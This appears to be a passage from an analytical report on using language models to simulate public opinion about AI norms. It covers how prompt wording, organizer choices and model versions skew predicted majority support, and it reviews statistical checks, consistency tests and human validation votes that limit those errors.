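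Several parties can influence which norms appear to have majority support. The organizer usually writes the prompt, but a platform may supply a default that most organizers never change, and the company behind the model can alter results by updating it. One company could fill all these roles if an AI developer consulted people on how its own models should behave and used one of those models to predict their answers. The developer would then control the settings that determine whether norms appear popular, including norms in which it has a commercial interest, such as a duty to publish mistakes.

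### Deliberate selection and unnoticed influence

An organizer can deliberately select prompts to raise or lower the predicted approval of a particular norm. One who opposes a norm can run ten prompts and report the lowest result, which lowers the predicted approval by about 1.5σ. This can change the outcome only for norms already fairly close to the cut-off, and it leaves unused runs as evidence. None of the studies discussed so far reports an organizer doing this in a real consultation.

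An organizer who writes one prompt in good faith and uses it without trying others gets no such gain. The prompt's error, relative to the average across reasonable prompts, is as likely to help a norm as to harm it. In a close case the prompt still decides the outcome, though nobody chose that outcome and probably nobody knows that the prompt determined it. With the TPP, for example, nearly a quarter of the orders would give the less common answer.

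Unnoticed influence could still have a larger total effect than a deliberate search for a favourable prompt. Suppose a platform's default prompt raises predictions for norms that sound responsible, and 100 consultations use it. Even if every organizer acts honestly and runs the prompt once, the errors all favour the same kind of norm, so they don't cancel out across consultations, just as a shared shift doesn't cancel out across participants. The default also affects every norm on the platform, while someone searching for a favourable prompt has to work on one norm at a time.

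Knowing an organizer's intent therefore helps in assigning blame but is of little use in estimating the size of the error. Proving that there was no manipulation rules out only the advantage gained by choosing a favorable prompt. The average across reasonable prompts may still be wrong, as it was in most of these studies, and neither honesty nor more prompts would correct that.

### The missing test on AI norms

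No published study appears to have given a model several wordings of a prediction prompt for the same AI norms and counted how many norms gained or lost predicted majority support. The estimates above come from general policy questions and may not apply to AI norms.

The nearest project is the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*. It gives a model a group's demographic profile and its answers to some questions, then has the model predict the group's percentages for another question, such as how acceptable it is to form an emotional bond with a chatbot. The real answers come from the Global Dialogues, a series of public consultations on AI. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries took part in six of these consultations in 2025. The framework was still a pilot when the organization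 announced it, and the announcement gives no results. The framework predicts percentages for groups, not each person's approval, and doesn't compare prompt wordings.

A test would also have to account for the wording of the norms themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" are logically equivalent but might receive different levels of agreement. It suggests using such pairs to find out whether people hold a considered view or are just endorsing a principle that sounds good, but it doesn't report doing so. A test that treated every change in a model's predictions as an error would penalize the model for correctly predicting such a difference.

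Human votes on AI norms suggest that majorities would reverse less often than they did for US policies, where reordering reversed two in 30. Typical statements in Collective Constitutional AI had a 75-point gap between agreement and disagreement, and the mental health objectives had almost unanimous support. But these processes set their cut-offs well above 50%, and many popular statements in Collective Constitutional AI only just reached or missed the cut-off. Some norms are also contested. Collective Constitutional AI included starting statements about prioritizing marginalized communities and about protecting free speech even when the content is harmful, to cover a range of views. Researchers who tested only principles such as honesty and respect would probably find few reversals at 50%, however sensitive the model was, because support for hardly any of those norms would be close enough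 to 50%.

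## Checks that limit the effect of wording

An organizer who runs a single prompt can't tell whether a norm's predicted majority depends on the prompt's wording. Running several paraphrases of the prompt shows how much predicted support varies. The organizer then has to decide whether a gap between two norms reflects a real difference in support or only that variation.

### Testing across paraphrases

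Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, found that the usual statistical tests are badly wrong when prompt wording varies. They studied simulated market research, in which personas react to two messages. A language model wrote profiles of 100 shoppers and 50 paraphrases of the sentence "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers". Ten models from the Mistral and Qwen families then played each shopper and answered yes or no when asked if the product interested them.

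For the main check, Helm and Priebe split the sneaker paraphrases into two halves and compared them as if they described different products. There was no real difference to find, so a test at the 5% level should have reported one about 5% of the time. They first tried the sign test, a standard method that counts how many shoppers favour each side and treats every shopper as a separate coin toss. With 50 shoppers, it reported a false difference in 31% to 72% of attempts, depending on the model and the number of paraphrases and repeats. (This leaves out one small model that always said yes.)

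The shoppers aren't separate coin tosses, because they all respond to the same paraphrases. If one half happens to contain phrases that make the model say yes more often, many shoppers lean that way together. Helm and Priebe estimate that 9% to 48% of the variation due to wording was common to all shoppers. Adding shoppers makes the false difference look more certain, just as adding participants doesn't remove an error they share. (The paper's proof that the sign test fails is weaker than the experiment, since its equations give both messages identical wording effects, which would cancel out.)

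Their alternative treats each paraphrase, instead of each shopper, as one observation. For paraphrase *j*, let d_j be the difference between the two messages, averaged over all shoppers. The test statistic is the mean of these differences over the M paraphrases:

T = (d_1 + d_2 + … + d_M) / M.

If the messages are equal, each d_j could just as easily have had the opposite sign. A program therefore flips the signs at random many times and recalculates the mean each time. The p-value is the share of these means that are at least as far from zero as T.

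Suppose an organizer compares two AI norms under six wordings of the instruction, and the first norm leads by 6, 4, 7, −1, 3 and 5 points, a mean of 4. There are 64 ways to assign plus or minus signs to the six leads, and four of them give a mean of at least 4 points in either direction, so the p-value is 4/64, or 6.3%. This is just short of significance at the usual 5% level, although a sign test on thousands of participants could easily have shown a clear lead. To test one norm against a 50% cut-off, the organizer can use predicted support minus 50 in place of the lead.

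In the sneaker experiment, the new test reported a false difference in 1% to 8% of attempts, close to the intended 5%. But it needs enough paraphrases to detect a real difference. Five paraphrases give only 32 sign patterns, and the observed pattern and its mirror image always count, so the exact p-value can't fall below 2/32, or 6.3%. An organizer who wanted to report "no significant difference" could use only five. Adding paraphrases helps more than repeating runs. When Helm and Priebe compared sneakers with boots on Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model, the test found a difference in 49% of attempts with five paraphrases and 20 repeats, and in every attempt with 20 paraphrases and five repeats.

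The organizer still decides what counts as a paraphrase. The sneaker list includes "running shoes" and "comfortable athletic shoes", which a shopper might reasonably want more or less than sneakers. If an organizer picks versions that all favour the same norm, the test will count that bias as a real difference. The result also applies to only one model. The results favoured sneakers with Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model and boots with Qwen's model of the same size, so Helm and Priebe recommend repeating the comparison on several models.

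### Mixing prompts at random

An organizer can also reduce the effect of any one wording by using different prompts for different participants. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) wrote three formats for the instruction and three for the persona, then randomly assigned each simulated respondent one of each. They also shuffled the questions, the facts in the persona and any answer options without a natural order.

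To see what this can achieve, write predicted support under prompt *v* as

predicted support_v = true support + B + w_v,

where B is an error that all the prompts share and w_v is the effect of that particular prompt. If K prompts have independent effects with standard deviation σ, and each covers an equal share of participants, the standard deviation of the average effect is σ/√K. Nine such prompts would reduce a standard deviation of 2 points to about 0.7. Nine combinations of three instructions and three personas achieve less, because they reuse the same parts. If the effects of the two parts simply add up, the standard deviation falls only to σ/√3, or about 1.2 points.

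Averaging does not change B. For example, if all nine prompts address the model as "you", the average keeps any bias towards socially approved answers that a third-person prompt would have reduced. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) lists five ways in which simulated people distort human behaviour, including stereotyping, ideological bias and excessive rationality. None of these is obviously linked to a particular phrasing, so a set of paraphrases would probably share them. An organizer who wants a certain result can also leave an unfavourable style out of the set before the random assignment.

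Kumagae and Kaneko show how much error can remain when prompts are randomized. They took 100 questions from each of two US surveys and treated a person's 100 answers as a single point. For each real respondent, they measured the distance to the nearest simulated one. They then divided the 95th percentile of these distances by the 95th percentile of distances between real respondents. A ratio of 1 means the simulation covers the public as well as a second sample of real people would.

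| | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Second sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |
| The same models, with each question's totals corrected | 1.13 to 1.15 | 1.18 to 1.23 |
| Each answer drawn at random from the real totals | 1.16 | 1.25 |

The last row describes respondents whose answers are unrelated to one another. Even they covered the public better than the uncorrected models did, although the comparison was not fair because that method had access to the real totals. Correcting the models' totals question by question helped, but a clear gap remained. Some models produced respondents who were too typical, and others produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real person. Because every prompt in the main experiment came from the randomized set, these scores don't measure how much the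 randomization helped.

Predicted support for a single norm depends only on the totals, so a simulation can get it right even if its respondents hold the wrong combinations of views. Those combinations matter when a process sorts participants into groups, as Polis does for group-aware consensus and as the abortion pilot did before writing candidate statements. Simulated participants could then form a group that doesn't exist among real participants, or leave out a real minority with unusual views. The models in this experiment had only demographic facts and up to three of their own earlier answers. Predictions based on a participant's own words might preserve the combinations better.

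Random assignment also makes the effect of each prompt hard to see. If an organizer divides 1,000 participants among nine prompts, each prompt covers about 111 people, and the margin of error for a result near 50% is about 9 points either way. Running every prompt on every participant takes nine times as many runs but lets the organizer compare the prompts directly. The organizer can then publish the prompts, the model version and the full range of predicted support across configurations. The spread that Cummins found across 252 configurations gives readers good reason to distrust a single figure. However, publishing these details doesn't reveal any runs that the organizer leaves out.

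### Consistency checks

Some errors show up without any comparison with real people, because the predictions contradict one another. Neumann and colleagues checked whether a model's harm ratings as an average person fell between its ratings as a man and as a woman. If men give a claim 2 out of 6 on average and women give it 4, the whole population can't give it 5. A consistent model must satisfy

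average rating = q × men's rating + (1 − q) × women's rating,

with q between 0 and 1. A weak test checks whether some such q exists for a large enough share of the claims on a topic. A strong test checks whether one value of q fits all of them, since the proportion of men in a population doesn't change from claim to claim.

Neumann and colleagues tried four wordings of the "average person" prompt on six models and four divisive topics, which gave 96 combinations. Only 12 passed the weak test when it required consistency on 80% of the claims, and two passed at 90%. The strong test had more passes, 19, probably because a combination passes whenever the data can't rule it out, and the two tests differ in how much they can rule out.

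The weak test can fail a model for a trivial error. If a model's average rating is 4.0 as a man and 4.1 as a woman, an average of 4.2 fails. Several of the newer models understated the differences between men and women, so some of their failures may be this small.

A second check uses claims for which the right pattern is obvious. Men and women should not differ on whether "A circle is round" is harmful, but they should differ on some claims about abortion. None of the nine models tested passed the full assessment. Seven gave significantly different ratings for men and women on the obvious, harmless claims, and the other two, GPT-4 and Mistral Large, showed no significant difference on abortion.

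Neumann and colleagues also use their comparison of successive GPT-3.5 Turbo versions as a stability test. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed even on the harmless claims, where the average rating under a woman's persona changed by 0.51 points between the first and last versions. None of the seven models in the preprint passed every check. An organizer can prevent drift between versions by using one fixed version of the model for the whole consultation, for as long as the provider offers it.

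Choosing the wording makes these checks easier to pass. About 20% of the 96 combinations of model, topic and wording passed the strong consistency test, but 8 of the 24 pairs of model and topic (33%) passed with at least one of the four wordings. Training can also help a model pass one check but not the others. After Neumann and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on average human ratings of 40 claims, it met every expectation about differences between men and women but passed the strong consistency test on only one topic in four. They warn against optimizing a model directly for the tests, because it could then pass them without predicting any better.

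A prompt that adds the same amount to every rating could change predicted support a great deal and still pass the consistency test, because the average would still lie between the two groups. Pairs of opposite norms can expose some of these shifts. For example, GPT-4o mini's trustee votes favored both raising tariffs and keeping them low, which showed that something was wrong even without a survey. But if a prompt raises support for one side of an issue and lowers it for the other, both figures can be wrong and still add up to 100%.

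### Comparing predictions with human answers

An organizer can measure errors in the predicted level of support by leaving some real votes out of the prompts, predicting them and comparing the predicted and actual totals. This check is more precise with more votes. Collective Constitutional AI has about 139 votes per statement, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points either way for a statement with support near 50%. A 5-point error on one statement would be hard to detect, but if all 275 statements had the same 5-point error, the average across them would show it clearly.

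An organizer who adjusts the prompt until the predictions match the held-out votes needs a second set of votes to test the result. A small panel could also vote on a random selection of the newly written norms, which would test the predictions on the statements they are meant for.

A process may also predict what people would think after hearing arguments, as the Korean simulation of a deliberative poll did. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) checks such predictions against America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 registered US voters. The voters completed a survey, received balanced briefing materials, discussed the issues and completed the survey again. Wali and Tayyab built personas from 13 facts about each voter and had five models answer the same questions with and without a briefing. They then compared the change in the models' answers with the change in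 the voters' answers.

The main results come from five questions about the opposing party, answered on a scale from 0 to 10. Four contained criticisms, such as the claim that "those people" were not thinking clearly.

| | Average change in hostility |
|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

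Simulated voters became more hostile with GPT-5.1 and hardly changed with DeepSeek. With the other three models, they moved in the same direction as the real voters but five to seven times as far. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the real voters also took part in moderated group discussions and sessions with experts, while the models received only text.

Wali and Tayyab also replaced the briefing with Wikipedia articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility fell by 0.75 points with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times the change in real people after several kinds of deliberation. Wali and Tayyab conclude that political content triggers GPT-5.1's shift in the wrong direction. The result also suggests that adding almost any text to the prompt can change the answers, which could explain more than half of Gemini's shift.

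Rewording the questions or the prompt can make a model look better on this check. When Wali and Tayyab named the opposing party instead of writing "those people", and left out independents, Gemini's change was −0.34, close to the human figure. Gemini's changes had gone in the wrong direction on 40% of the questions. Moving the persona to the start of the prompt eliminated these errors, but the average change was still 5.6 times too large. An organizer who tries enough variants may find one that passes on this poll but fails on the next subject.

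One recommended check is to run a small deliberative poll on the organizer's own subject before using the model. If the model's predictions move in the wrong direction on questions about group identity, the organizer shouldn't use it. If they move too far, the organizer can scale the predicted changes down. This check doesn't test the model's predictions of starting opinions. On one question, GPT-5.1 was 3.2 points below the real participants before any briefing, and predicting the change perfectly would leave that error in place.

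The most relevant human answers on AI norms come from the Global Dialogues. The Collective Intelligence Project uses them in its Digital Twin Evaluation Framework to score models' predictions of a group's answers. The framework tests whether these predictions are accurate, adapt to new information about a group, and are equally good for different populations.

Some answers are close enough to 50% to make the test demanding. Zarinah Agnew, the organization's research director, reports that 56.6% of respondents trusted AI chatbots, while 34.6% trusted AI companies. A prediction 7 points too low for chatbots would wrongly show that only a minority trusted them. Views on whether AI could be conscious also differed sharply between regions, so a model could predict the worldwide result well and still be wrong about Arabic-speaking countries. The organization has published some of these figures,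 so later models may have seen them in training, which would make the test easier.

A good score would not validate an organizer's own prompt for predicting individual approval. An organizer could choose the top model from the project's planned public ranking and then give it an untested instruction. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) also points out that institutions have no shared standard for what is "representative enough", so an organizer can decide whether a score is good enough after seeing it.

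### A final human vote

Of these checks, only a human vote on the final statements, like the fresh-sample ratings in the abortion pilot, gives a result that doesn't depend on predictions.

The number of votes needed depends on how many statements there are and how close their support is to the cut-off. When support for a norm is near 50%, estimating it with a margin of error of 3 points takes about 1,070 votes from randomly chosen people. One group of that size could vote on a list of five norms in a few minutes. A list of 95, the number of principles in the public constitution, would need about 101,000 votes, more than two and a half times as many as Collective Constitutional AI collected. If each person cast 28 votes, the median for a first session on Polis, that would take about 3,600 people. Confirming that a norm with 52% support has a majority requires a margin of error below 2 points,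 which takes more than 2,400 votes on that norm alone.

The organizer can save money by asking people to vote only on norms whose predicted support is near the cut-off. But predictions then determine the outcome for every other norm, including any whose predicted support a shared bias has moved far from the cut-off. The organizer also still writes the ballot, and people respond differently to "forbid" and "not allow", so favourable wording can gain votes. A vote establishes support only for the exact words on the ballot, so an organizer who later edits a norm needs another vote.

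The organizer can check whether the predictions have kept popular norms off the ballot by putting a random sample of the rejected norms to a vote. Suppose the predictions remove 180 of 275 norms and the organizer puts 20 of the 180 to a vote. If three of the 20 pass, about 27 of the rejected norms would probably have passed. If none pass, the result is reassuring but not conclusive, because it is still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with up to about 14% of the rejected norms, or 25, being popular enough to pass.

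Random selection matters because an organizer who chose the 20 statements by hand could pick the least popular ones. The sample also covers only statements that someone wrote down. When a model writes the candidates and its own predictions decide which ones survive each round, a norm may never be written, so no one could add it to the ballot. Letting participants propose norms for the final vote can fill part of that gap, though each proposal needs about a thousand more votes.
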